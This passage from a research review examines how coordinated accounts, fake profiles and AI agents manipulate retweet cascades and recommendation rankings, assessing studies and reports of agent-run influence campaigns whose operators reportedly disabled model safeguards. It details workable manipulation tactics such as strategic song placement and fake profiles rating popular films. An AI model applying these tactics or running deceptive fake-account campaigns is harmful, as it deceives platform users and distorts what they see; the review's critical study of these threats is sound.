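where $x$ is the coordinated share of accounts and $y$ is the mixed share of links. According to this curve, mixed links make up 15% of the total when 10% of accounts are coordinated, 46% when half are, and 52% when three quarters are. The researchers concluded that a limited number of coordinated accounts is "a particularly effective manipulation tactic", and that adding more is pointless once they make up half the cascade.

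The data don't support the first part of that conclusion. Mixed links can run in either direction, so they include coordinated accounts retweeting ordinary ones. Six of the nine links in the example tree are mixed, but in two of those (A to B and C to I) the coordinated account is the retweeter. Many of the mixed links in the real data were probably also coordinated accounts retweeting ordinary ones, since every tweet in the study had an ordinary author and coordinated accounts tended to be near the top of the cascade.

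The levelling off is also close to what chance would produce. If accounts were labelled at random, the mixed share of links would be about $2x(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the coordinated share of accounts. This peaks at 50% when half the accounts are coordinated. At 10% coordinated it would be 18%, slightly more than the fitted curve gives. Above the halfway point, random labels would make the mixed share fall, whereas the fitted curve stays roughly flat. This difference may be partly because the original authors are ordinary accounts, so links to them are mixed even when every retweeter is coordinated.

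The curve is therefore not evidence that small groups are especially good at drawing in ordinary accounts. It also shows proportions rather than numbers of accounts, so a cascade of six accounts and a cascade of 6,000 could be at the same point on it.

### How close they came to the best placement

Coordinated accounts can also be judged against how well they could have done. *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades* (Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024) defines a group's influence on a cascade as the number of ordinary accounts directly below a coordinated one. In the example tree, these are F, G, H and J, so the influence is 4.

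They applied this measure to 4,119 UK cascades with at least 15 accounts, at least one of them coordinated. In simulated trees, a group with unlimited accounts did best when it made up about 30% of the tree, where its influence was about 60% of the tree's size. In the largest UK cascades, coordinated accounts made up roughly 1% of the total and had an influence of roughly 10%.

A shortage of accounts was only part of the explanation. Di Marco and colleagues compared the real group with a "greedy" method that places the same number of accounts one at a time wherever they add the most influence, then swaps positions as long as that increases it. The real accounts matched this method only in small cascades. Overall, the distribution of their influence was much closer to that of randomly placed accounts (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.097, where 0 means identical) than to that of the greedy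 method (4.278).

A follow-up in September 2026, by some of the same researchers, replaced the greedy method with an exact one. Trying every placement quickly becomes impractical, since there are already 480,700 ways to place seven accounts in a tree of 25. The exact method instead starts at the ends of the branches and works up. For each account $v$ and each number $i$, it stores the highest influence that $i$ coordinated accounts can have in the part of the tree headed by $v$. It stores one value, $a_v(i)$, for the case where $v$ is ordinary and another, $b_v(i)$, for the case where $v$ is coordinated:

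$$a_v(i) = \max \sum_w \max\{a_w(i_w),\, b_w(i_w)\} \quad \text{with } \sum_w i_w = i$$

$$b_v(i) = \max \sum_w \max\{1 + a_w(i_w),\, b_w(i_w)\} \quad \text{with } \sum_w i_w = i - 1$$

Here $w$ runs over the accounts directly below $v$, and $i_w$ is the number of coordinated accounts in the branch headed by $w$. The outer maximum is over all ways to divide the coordinated accounts among the branches. The "1 +" counts an ordinary account directly below a coordinated one. In the second line only $i - 1$ accounts are left to divide, because one is already placed at $v$.

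The researchers defined efficiency as the observed influence divided by the best possible influence with the same number of accounts. Efficiency was high mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts. It fell quickly as cascades and groups got larger, and settled at around 10%. The greedy method had come very close to the true optimum, so the exact method confirmed the earlier result.

This is a demanding standard because the best placement can include the tweet's author. In the example, the best positions for three accounts are A, B and I, which give an influence of 6, so the real group's efficiency is 4/6, or 67%. But A wrote the tweet, and Cinelli and colleagues had excluded tweets by coordinated authors. If A's position is also excluded, no placement gives more than 4, and the group's efficiency is 100%. The real figures could change a lot too, because many people retweet directly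 from the author. Efficiency in the UK cascades is low partly because the coordinated accounts, which didn't write the tweets, are compared with placements that can include the author.

In the largest cascades, the coordinated accounts had more influence than expected by chance. The average account in any tree has just under one account directly below it, so a random 1% of accounts would have an influence of about 1%. The coordinated accounts had roughly ten times that. They resemble randomly placed accounts overall mostly because of the many smaller cascades. Their advantage in the largest cascades may not have come from coordination, since superspreaders may have more followers than most people.

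### State-backed campaigns

The follow-up also looked at campaigns that Twitter had attributed to governments. These accounts better fit what people usually mean by manipulation, because Twitter had identified them as part of an operation rather than just finding them similar to each other. The data come from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), which paired 26 such campaigns with control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days.

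Full cascades weren't available, so the researchers built a network of who had retweeted whom and simulated spread across it. The campaign's accounts started with a message, and each account that received it had one 30% chance to pass it along each of its links. The researchers ran this simulation 20 times per campaign, using only networks with at least 500 accounts. They then repeated it with two other sets of starting accounts, one chosen at random and one from the network's core, which they found by repeatedly removing the least-connected accounts until a dense centre remained.

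Core accounts generally reached the most people and random accounts the fewest, but the campaigns' results varied widely. Most Iranian campaigns reached more accounts than the core did, and those from Ecuador and Cuba also did well. Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally reached fewer accounts than the core. Changing the 30% probability to values between 10% and 90% left the ranking of the three strategies largely unchanged.

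The table gives the size of six of the campaigns in Seckin and colleagues' data, alongside the result for each country.

| Campaign | Campaign accounts | Posts per campaign account | Posts per control account | Country's reach compared with the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 787 | 890 | 36 | Higher |
| Cuba | 503 | 9,547 | 45 | Higher |
| Iran (2nd of 6) | 389 | 3,347 | 50 | Mostly higher |
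| China (1st of 2) | 699 | 2,715 | 42 | Generally lower |
| Russia (1st of 5) | 3,293 | 555 | 58 | Generally lower |
| Thailand | 455 | 47 | 48 | Generally lower |

Campaigns with more accounts didn't clearly perform better. Russia's largest campaign had over eight times as many accounts as the Iranian one in the table. Across all the networks, the correlation between a campaign's number of accounts and its performance relative to the core was only 0.14 (p = 0.61). But judging by those two figures, the sample was about 15 networks, too few to rule out a moderately strong relationship.

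The number of posts per account points to a possible bias. Seckin and colleagues had the campaign accounts' complete timelines, some going back more than a decade, but only short extracts from the control accounts. They warn that this could affect any comparison between the two. A network built from such data records far more of what campaign accounts did, which may make them look more central than they were. It could also make them look less central, because many retweets of campaign accounts by ordinary users would be missing.

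The simulation also treats every link as equally likely to carry a message, regardless of the message's content or whether people are still paying attention. It measures how well placed a campaign was to spread messages, not how far they actually spread. A more scattered group can sometimes reach more people than the core accounts, which are closely connected to each other and so have overlapping audiences.

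To check whether the two approaches agreed, the researchers extracted one tree from each campaign's network and measured efficiency as they had for the UK. Most campaigns came close to the best possible placement. The UAE, Cuba, Ecuador, the second Iranian campaign and the first Russian one did so even with many coordinated accounts. The Russian result is somewhat inconsistent with Russia's generally weak performance in the simulations.

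These efficiencies are far above the 10% or so in the larger UK cascades. The researchers suggest that the UK groups may have been ineffective, or that the detection method picked out the wrong accounts. Another likely reason is that the UK data excluded everything coordinated accounts wrote themselves, while a state-backed account could be at the top of its own tree. The trees also differ because those for the state-backed campaigns combine retweets of many different posts.

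### Large cascades without a large audience

The UK data can't directly test the common assumption that a small, tightly coordinated group can reliably inflate a cascade, and they give little indirect support for it. The state-backed campaigns suggest that only some groups are well placed to spread messages. More recent data from X also show that a cascade can be large without reaching many outsiders.

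Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts in posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half its posts used wording that several accounts had posted and at least one of them had posted more than once. X had suspended 97% of these accounts by the time the researchers checked. In cascades with at least 1,000 reactions, most reactions to the coordinated posts came from other coordinated accounts. But posts with potentially harmful or illegal material attracted a relatively high share of reactions from outside the Chinese-language population.

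The operation was large, but its accounts were crude and mostly not political, so a more careful operation might do better. Still, anyone who judged their success by the number of reactions would have greatly overestimated it.

On X, a user can undo a repost and then repost again, which puts the post back in followers' timelines. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of these repeated reposts, using 4.43 billion reposts over a year, all from cascades with at least 1,000 reactions. The study matched posts that had received repeated reposts early on with posts that hadn't but had grown similarly up to that point, then compared how many new accounts reacted afterwards.

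A post's later growth was linked less to the number of repeat reposts than to the reach of the accounts making them. Toya and colleagues estimated an account's reach from how many new people typically reacted after it reposted other things once. They describe repeat reposting as mostly reaching the same audience again and reinforcing posts that were already growing. The study was exploratory, and matching can't rule out that popular accounts choose posts that are about to take off anyway. If the result holds, ten accounts with few followers gain little by reposting something ten times each.

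That limit may not apply to votes, because a forum's ranking formula doesn't depend on who cast them. A group that is badly placed in a retweet network could still push a post up the front page.

Retweets may have a similar effect through the platform's feed algorithm, which none of these studies could observe. Cinelli and colleagues wanted to measure how well coordinated accounts deceive feed algorithms, but they had no record of what Twitter showed to whom. If a burst of coordinated retweets led Twitter to recommend a tweet to thousands of strangers, some of them might retweet it. Researchers rebuilding the cascade would then leave those strangers unconnected or credit someone they followed, rather than the coordinated accounts. Cascade data could therefore miss the amplification that matters most for popularity ranking, whereas in a simulated recommender researchers can see every item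 that each account is shown.

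## How much of a recommendation feed a coordinated group can capture

Researchers can run the same simulated recommender with and without a coordinated group to measure what the group gains. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) did this in *CoSimRec*, using data on news, films and music.

### Climbing the ranking without reaching anyone

Studies of fake ratings have often measured how far the ratings move an item up a ranking, which can be misleading because people see only the top of the list. In one test, Li and colleagues added fake user profiles to a film recommender to promote a single obscure film.

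| Fake profiles | Average climb | Users with the film in their top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,253 places | 0% |
| 10% | 1,375 places | 5.5% |
| 20% | 1,418 places | 97% |

With 5% fake profiles, the film overtook more than a thousand others but still ranked too low for anyone to see it. Increasing the fake profiles from 10% to 20% raised the film by only 43 more places on average, but that was enough to move it from about one in 18 top-20 lists to nearly all of them.

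The platform's operator might not have noticed. nDCG, a common measure of recommendation quality, is higher when items that a user likes appear near the top of the list. It fell only slightly, from 0.0293 with no fake profiles to 0.0283 with 20% fake profiles.

*Exposure gain* measures what ordinary accounts actually see. It is the share of their recommendation slots that promoted items take, minus the share those items would have had without the group:

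$$\text{exposure gain} = \frac{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of slots in ordinary accounts' lists, and $P$ is the number of those slots that promoted items fill, counted separately in the runs with and without the group. Slots in the coordinated accounts' own lists don't count. If 100 ordinary accounts each see ten items, there are 1,000 slots. If promoted items fill 40 of them without the group and 190 with it, the exposure gain is (190 − 40)/1,000, or 0.15.

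### Results for news, films and music

Each main run of CoSimRec had 200 simulated users, 1,000 items and 30 steps, and the coordinated group promoted 40 of the items. Li and colleagues based the users' interests on real records of news clicks, film ratings and music listening.

At each step, the coordinated accounts interacted with promoted items and the recommender updated its ranking. Every ordinary account then received a list of ten items and clicked, liked, commented or shared according to a probability formula. Those reactions went into the next update, so the simulation includes the feedback loop described earlier. The researchers ran the simulation with ten random seeds and matched each run to one without the coordinated group.

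They compared three ways of ranking items: at random, by popularity, and by a mix of popularity and other factors such as freshness, quality and the user's own interests ("mixed" in the table below).

| Ranking | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Popularity | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Mixed | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.394 |

The group's activity made no difference under random ranking, as expected. The other six gains were all clearly above zero. For music ranked by popularity, the group captured an additional 47% of everything ordinary accounts saw.

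The group made 1,120 interactions over the 30 steps, and ordinary accounts had at most 60,000 slots between them. The music result therefore amounts to as many as 25 extra appearances per interaction. For news ranked by popularity, the figure is about 1.4.

Taking users' own interests into account didn't reliably reduce the coordinated group's gain. The mixed ranking reduced it somewhat for music but more than tripled it for news.

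Li and colleagues suggest that music was the most vulnerable because people return to the same artists, so popularity lasts, whereas news quickly goes out of date. They didn't test this explanation. The simulated users reacted by the same formula in all three cases, so the differences aren't evidence about how real listeners and news readers behave.

The exposure gain of 0.470 also depends on the group having 40 items to promote, enough to fill a ten-item list four times over. A group with a single post could take at most one of the ten slots, an exposure gain of 0.1.

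Language models played only a small part in the study. In one side test with news, GPT-5 nano scored influential users' likely responses to each item, and the exposure gain was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. The test lasted three steps instead of 30. The prompts also included a risk rating for each item, and the ratings for promoted items came from a different distribution. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an audience of AI agents would affect the gain.

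### Audience size, volume and timing

Li and colleagues also increased the number of users from 200 to 500 and then 1,000, while keeping the group and its number of interactions the same. On the music data, the exposure gain fell as the audience grew. They explain this as the same effort being spread over more slots. For example, a group that wins 1,000 slots has half of them if there are 2,000 in total, but a tenth if there are 10,000.

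That can't be the whole explanation for popularity ranking. If everyone sees the same top ten, an item that reaches it appears in every list, whether there are 200 or 1,000, so its share of the slots stays the same. A larger audience probably matters because it also reacts to everything else, which makes the top ten harder to reach. Ten votes help a post much more in a community where good posts get 15 than in one where they get 500. The result applies only to a group that stays the same size, and a larger platform may attract larger groups.

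It is also unclear how much the group gained from acting at the same time. The gains in the table come from accounts that focused on the same items within short periods. Li and colleagues found that these accounts gained more exposure than accounts that spread their interactions out, but the synchronised accounts also made about twice as many interactions (1,120 against 552). The difference could come from volume, timing or both, and separating them would take two groups with equal numbers of interactions. CoSimRec therefore can't show whether the ten agents in the opening example benefit from voting within the same minute rather than over an afternoon.

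### How many fake profiles a graph-based recommender takes

The test with the obscure film used LightGCN, a recommender that builds a network linking users to the items they have interacted with, and represents each user and item partly by its neighbours in that network. A fake profile that rates only the promoted film does little to connect that film to real users. Li and colleagues therefore had each fake profile also rate 20 popular films, which linked the promoted film to everyone who had rated those films.

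They then ran a longer test on a larger set of film ratings. This time the recommender retrained after the fake profiles arrived, and simulated users' reactions fed into later updates. The researchers promoted nine films, from obscure to popular, one at a time.

With up to 15% fake profiles, the exposure gain was essentially zero. At 20%, it averaged no more than about 0.002. At 25%, it jumped to around 0.035 and was positive for every film and every random seed. Adding more fake profiles didn't increase it further. The film's initial popularity made almost no difference. Fake profiles that didn't rate the 20 popular films had almost no effect at any level.

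The group promoted only one film here, so a gain of 0.035 is larger than it looks next to 0.470. If the lists had ten places, as in the main experiments, 0.035 means that the film appeared in about a third of them.

The 25% isn't a general threshold, since 20% was enough in the smaller dataset to put a film in almost every user's top 20. Both tests also used only five random seeds and one way of choosing the popular films. If the requirement is anywhere near this high in practice, it would be a serious obstacle on a large, established platform, but a much smaller one on a new site where one person can register thousands of accounts.

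### Small groups that know where to put a song

A group may need far fewer accounts if it understands what the recommender learns from. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies how fans could promote a little-known song. Each fan adds the song once to a playlist of their own, and the group agrees on where in the playlist to put it.

The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer has deployed to its users. They trained it on almost a million Spotify playlists, some of which contained the added song, and checked how often it recommended the song for playlists it hadn't seen. They measured success relative to the group's size:

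$$\text{amplification} = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(0)}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of playlists that the fans control, and $S(\alpha)$ is the share of new playlists for which the model recommends the song. An amplification of 1 means the model recommends the song in proportion to its presence in the training data.

With about 250 playlists, or 0.025% of the total, the fans achieved an amplification of up to 25. At that level, the model recommended the song for roughly 0.6% of new playlists, 40 times as often as it recommended the average song that appeared in the same number of playlists.

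This worked because the model learns which songs tend to follow which. The smallest groups did best by placing the song they were promoting right after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that rare song, so a single example of what follows it can outweigh the existing data. Groups with at least 0.1% of the playlists could instead place the promoted song just before a popular one, which trained the model to recommend it after the songs that usually precede the popular one. With 2% of the playlists, amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the promoted song for about a fifth of new playlists.

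Fans who put the song at the same fixed position in every playlist gained almost nothing from the same number of additions. Placing it at random positions was also largely ineffective for small groups but worked better as the group grew.

To find the rarest songs, fans need to know how popular songs are across the whole platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that public information was good enough. Using stream counts collected from Spotify's website in 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the full effect, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

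The added song rarely displaced songs that listeners would have wanted, and no artist lost out disproportionately. The researchers see this as a way for overlooked artists to gain exposure, but acknowledge that one person with enough playlists could do the same for personal gain. That person would have to make the playlists look natural. The fans' playlists in the experiment already did, because they were randomly sampled from real ones.

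### A few users who make everyone's filter stricter

Coordinated users can also make recommendations worse without promoting anything. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) examines a recently proposed type of recommender that uses a "Not Interested" button to limit unwanted videos. The recommender predicts how likely each user is to flag each video, and removes videos whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is the same for everyone, and the system sets it strictly enough to keep the average share of flagged videos below a chosen limit. It often replaces the removed videos with ones the user has already watched.

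A group can take advantage of the shared cut-off by flagging videos that the system considers safe. Those videos stay in the feed until the filter becomes very strict, so the average stays high and the system keeps tightening the filter for everyone. De Toni and colleagues proved that the expected share of unwanted videos for other users, $R$, satisfies

$$R \le \max\left(0,\; L - \frac{K}{Q+1}\, r\right)$$

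where $L$ is the limit, $K$ is the number of coordinated users among the $Q$ users whose feedback sets the cut-off, and $r$ is the share of their recommended videos that the coordinated users flag. If the limit is 2% and 1% of users flag everything they see, the system has to bring everyone else down to about 1%, half of what the platform intended.

In practice the limit would be far lower than 2%, because people hardly ever flag videos. In the data De Toni and colleagues used, from the video platform Kuaishou, users flagged only about two in every 100,000 videos, so a few determined users can easily outweigh everyone else's flags.

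In simulations with this data, about 40 coordinated users, or 1% of the total, reduced nDCG for everyone else by up to 20%. Other users saw fewer unwanted videos, but up to 80% of their recommendations were videos they had seen before.

The 20% is a worst case, since the group would have to know the system's hidden risk predictions to choose the right videos. De Toni and colleagues also tested a group of 0.2% of users who flagged a tenth of the videos they saw. With access to the hidden predictions, the group reduced nDCG by about 10%. Flagging the most-liked videos instead, which anyone could do, reduced it by about 2%.

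The group also couldn't choose what disappeared from other people's feeds. Flagging one category of videos reduced its exposure no more than flagging a similar number of videos at random. The system used the flags only to set the shared cut-off, which depended on how many recommended videos people flagged, not on the videos' topic.

When De Toni and colleagues gave each user a separate cut-off, flags affected only the feed of the person who made them. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG for other users by 0.3 and removed about 99% of the repeated videos. The weakness therefore comes from the shared cut-off in this design, so the findings don't apply to every platform with a "Not Interested" button.

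### When a group helps a neglected minority

Coordinated users sometimes want to improve other people's recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. On TikTok, for example, some readers make a point of engaging with books by marginalised authors because they think the algorithm neglects those authors.

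Fedorova and colleagues modelled a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in a table of users' ratings. It excludes any pattern whose strength, called its singular value, is below a cut-off.

Suppose 4,000 readers each like one of 100 popular books, with 40 fans per book, and four other readers like only a niche book. Everyone rates their favourite 5 and everything else 0. In this simple case, each book has its own pattern, whose strength is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings:

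$$\text{popular: } \sqrt{40 \times 5^2} \approx 31.6 \qquad \text{niche: } \sqrt{4 \times 5^2} = 10$$

If the cut-off is 20, the recommender learns nothing about the niche book and gives its four fans popular books that they don't like.

Suppose 40 of the other readers try to help by rating the niche book 3. Whether this works depends on which popular books they like. If each is a fan of a different popular book, the weakest pattern in the table has a strength of about 21. The recommender keeps every pattern, so all 4,004 readers get their favourite. If the 40 are all fans of the same popular book, liking the niche book appears to go with liking that one. The weakest pattern then has a strength of only 8.5, and the recommender still gives the four readers the popular book.

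Fedorova and colleagues proved general conditions under which this kind of help works. The added ratings have to be high enough to lift the niche item above the cut-off, but lower than the helpers' ratings of their own favourites. When these conditions hold, some of the neglected users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The main proofs assume that the majority and minority share no tastes, although the researchers also give versions with looser assumptions.

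They then tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a website where readers track books. They trained a small language model to pick two books out of four that a reader would want to add to their shelf. It did badly with ten little-known authors, picking their books for between 7% and 58% of the readers who had added them. The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of readers of popular books each added a book by one of the ten authors and interacted with some of the authors' older work. After retraining, the model picked the right book for at least 90% of each author's interested readers. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

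Getting 80% of readers to take part would be hard, though Fedorova and colleagues expect that smaller groups would also work. There were only 10 to 26 interested test readers per author. Books that most readers of popular fiction have added are no longer niche in the model's training data, so the model may have simply learned that they are popular. If so, it would also recommend them to people who don't want them. The overall accuracy figure probably wouldn't reveal this, because the wrong answers in that test were random books and would rarely include these ten.

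Exposure gain counts a slot the same way whether or not the person wanted the item in it, so the same gain can come from helping neglected readers or from pushing unwanted items on everyone.

### Matching the signal that the ranking rewards

Li and colleagues conclude that a coordinated group succeeds when its behaviour matches what the ranking rewards. Their results for two versions of matrix factorisation, a technique that estimates people's tastes from a table of their interactions, fit this well. On the music data, the exposure gain was 0.259 with one version and 0.015 with the other. The versions differ mainly in how they weigh items that a user has interacted with against items they haven't.

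In *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*, Mehta, State and colleagues (2022) simulated Reddit and also found that the ranking rule mattered a great deal. They modelled 2,500 users on the real activity of people who posted in the site's main politics community, and ran the simulation with and without a coordinated group under five of Reddit's sorting options: "controversial", "rising", "top", "new" and "best". With similar amounts of coordinated activity, "controversial" led to far more views of disinformation, while "rising" almost eliminated them.

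The result for "rising" is surprising, because that option favours recent posts with many upvotes and comments, which a group can easily supply. One possible explanation is that the group was downvoting posts to bury them, since Mehta and colleagues describe the scenario as brigading. "Controversial" is the only one of the five options that counts downvotes in a post's favour. But they also describe the coordinated accounts as amplifying posts, so it isn't clear which behaviour produced the result. The findings are preliminary, and the paper shows them only in charts, without exact figures.

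Most of this evidence was interpreted after the fact, when it is easy to say that a group's behaviour matched the ranking. The playlist study is the best support for the idea because Baumann and Mendler-Dünner first worked out where to place the song, based on how such models learn, and then showed that the placement worked.

How hard it is for a group to work out what its members should do depends on the platform. The playlist group needed data on which songs were rare, and the "Not Interested" group needed hidden predictions to have its full effect. On a forum that ranks posts by votes, the owner of ten agents needs no such information to know that they should all upvote the same post.

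## How AI agents coordinate, compared with people and scripted bots

To push a post up a ranking together, the members of a group must all choose the same post. People usually agree on a target by talking to each other, and whoever writes a scripted bot chooses its target. An AI agent can read a feed and choose for itself, so a group of agents might coordinate with far less direction.

### Ten agents promoting a candidate

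In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much direction such a group needs. They simulated a social network like X with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaign agents were instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary accounts with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these sympathised with the campaign's message and half opposed it.

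The researchers gave the campaign agents three different levels of information and ran each version three times for 50 steps. In the first version, the agents knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In the second, the prompt also named each agent's nine teammates. In the third, the agents knew their teammates and also deliberated every five steps. They received figures on how their recent posts had done, and each made three recommendations, which a separate "orchestrator" agent condensed into five strategies for the whole group.

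| | Goal only | Teammates named | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reshares that went to each other | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of their comments that went to each other | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Reshare similarity | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Average cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Reshare similarity measures the overlap between the posts that two agents reshared, using the same kind of weighted score that researchers applied to the UK election accounts. It was 0.11 among ordinary agents.

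Orlando and colleagues emphasise that naming teammates did nearly as much as deliberation. That is clearly true of how much the agents reshared each other but less true of the other measures, since naming teammates accounts for a little under half of the total rise in reshare similarity and a little over half of the rise in cascade size.

It is also unclear whether the second prompt, which named teammates, included instructions for coordinating. The main text says that the agents received no guidelines on how to coordinate, but the appendix says that this prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, some of the improvement may come from those instructions rather than the names.

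The goal-only result doesn't have this problem, and it is more surprising. Each campaign agent's teammates were nine of the 49 other accounts (18%), yet they received 82% of its reshares. The agents probably found each other's posts by their content. An agent looking for posts that praise a particular candidate and use a particular hashtag will mostly find posts by agents with the same instructions, so it can support its teammates without knowing that it has any.

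Some agents also responded to engagement. One said it reshared a post because the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates". A language model's stated reason isn't a reliable account of why it acted, but if this one is right, a few early reactions to a post could lead the rest of the group to engage with it too.

### What the campaign gained

Ordinary agents reshared campaign posts more often when the campaign agents had more information, but they still left about 0.33 comments per post, and the audience became no more diverse. Over 80% of sympathetic agents had used the hashtag after seeing ten campaign posts, while opposed agents needed more exposure. Resharing a post that contained the hashtag counted as using it, so an agent could use it without changing its mind.

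The cascade sizes include the campaign's own activity. In the goal-only version, an average cascade had 2.84 reshares and comments after the original post, and about 1.08 of them came from ordinary agents. If the two sets of figures cover the same posts, the campaign agents produced roughly 60% of the responses. The proportion is about the same in the other two versions.

The differences in cascade size are also uncertain because each version was run only three times. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.20 to 0.43, while the averages for the three versions differ by 0.30 to 0.72. Orlando and colleagues report that cascades were significantly larger in both better-informed versions than in the goal-only version, but their test compared individual posts, and posts from the same run aren't independent.

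The simulation provides little evidence about popularity ranking. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed and the other half was chosen at random from everyone else, so early reactions couldn't lift a post above its competitors. CoSimRec found no exposure gain under random ranking. A feed that promoted posts with more engagement might have made the campaign much more effective, but the researchers didn't test one.

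The campaign also controlled a fifth of all accounts, a far larger share than ten agents would have on a real platform. A random number generator partly determined when agents posted, reshared or commented, so the results don't show how well they would time their actions. There was no version without a campaign, so nobody can calculate what the ten agents gained over ten unconnected ones.

### Influence campaigns run with AI agents

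By 2026, governments and companies were trying something similar on real networks. Citing security researchers and anonymous US officials, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times that September that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). According to these sources, the operators downloaded Chinese open models and in most cases turned off the safeguards. They then set hundreds of agents to open fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, fill them with false posts and coordinate what they said. The officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The sources also described the campaigns as crude.

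The best evidence of reach concerns the Iranian campaign, whose accounts posed as ordinary Americans and posted memes attacking the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers, according to the part of the Times report that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had almost certainly described the same network a month earlier, with 31 Instagram accounts, four Facebook accounts and about 79,400 Instagram followers.

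However, follower counts are a poor measure of influence. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), a Meta spokesperson called the accounts' engagement "meaningful but limited" and said that none of their attempts to arrange collaborations with politicians and news outlets had worked. An earlier Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers but minimal engagement from real users, according to The Record.

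It is also unclear how much of the Iranian campaign the agents ran. Meta says only that AI generated some of the content, and notes elsewhere in its report that it hadn't yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale". The claim that agents opened and managed the accounts therefore depends on the Times's sources, who may have seen intelligence that Meta didn't have or didn't publish.

More is known about one of the Israeli campaigns, by the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, because its co-founder Maor Sellek talked to the Times. According to the Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of the interview, IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents used them to boost engagement by commenting on posts, and Sellek said they weren't very successful.

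Sellek has a reason to play down the results, since IntelEye says it was doing defensive research and not trying to influence anyone. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) adds that Sellek admitted the company should have told the platforms, and that Meta had removed most of the accounts. Few details are available about the Chinese campaign.

Another operation in Meta's report more closely resembles ten agents upvoting their owner's post. A network based in Israel, which Meta thinks worked for several paying clients, posted from a set of main accounts and used clusters of automated accounts to comment on those posts. AI wrote the comments to fit each post and help it reach more people. The operators called this "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed one or more of the network's 1,044 Instagram accounts, but Meta doesn't report how many did so because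 of the comments. Meta's description suggests the network used fairly simple software that requested text from an AI service, not agents that decided for themselves what to do.

Other networks use AI without necessarily using agents. Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?*, reports that the watchdog FakeReporter found more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis and amplifying the far-right party Otzma Yehudit. A person or a script could equally well have run these profiles.

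These campaigns show that people can put agents in charge of large numbers of accounts. They don't show that the agents got posts promoted by a ranking algorithm, because nobody has published what the platforms would have shown users otherwise. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it still an open question whether such campaigns change anyone's opinion.

### People, scripts and agents compared

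No study has given people, scripts and AI agents the same task and compared the results. The table combines evidence from different settings, and entries in italics are inferences.

| | People | Scripted bots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per account | *Labour for every action* | *Very little once the script works* | *Computing for every action, but little labour* |
| Speed | Hours on average in the UK election data | Many posts in very short succession | *Slower than scripts at voting, faster than people at writing* |
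| Endurance | Years, for a well-funded organisation | *Until the platform blocks them or changes its site* | *Day and night, until the platform removes the accounts* |
| Variety of text | *High, unless people copy and paste* | Low | Different wording, similar meaning |
| Adaptation | New tactics after accounts are removed | *None until someone edits the script* | New strategies based on engagement, in a simulation |
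| Traces | Shared targets | Identical text and bursts of activity | Shared targets and similar content |

Agents save labour, but they still need accounts. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes traditional bot farms as labour-intensive, and an agent can do much of that work. But nine in ten of the accounts IntelEye bought didn't work, so each working account cost ten times the purchase price. Accounts are at least plentiful. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they were older and looked more trustworthy. People and scripts can use such accounts just as agents can. On a site as open to mass registration as early Moltbook, the cost of accounts would hardly matter.

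An agent can't cast votes faster than a script, because a vote is a single request that a script can send without first running a language model. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, one step for 50 agents took about an hour on research hardware. Commercial systems would be much faster, but still slower than a script that doesn't read anything. Agents are more useful for work that involves reading and writing, such as finding a suitable post and leaving a relevant comment.

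An efficient operation might therefore use an agent to pick the target and a script to cast the votes. Meta describes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that used language models to write articles and apparently used scripts to post the same narratives from different accounts in quick succession. Only about 500 accounts followed it on Instagram. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

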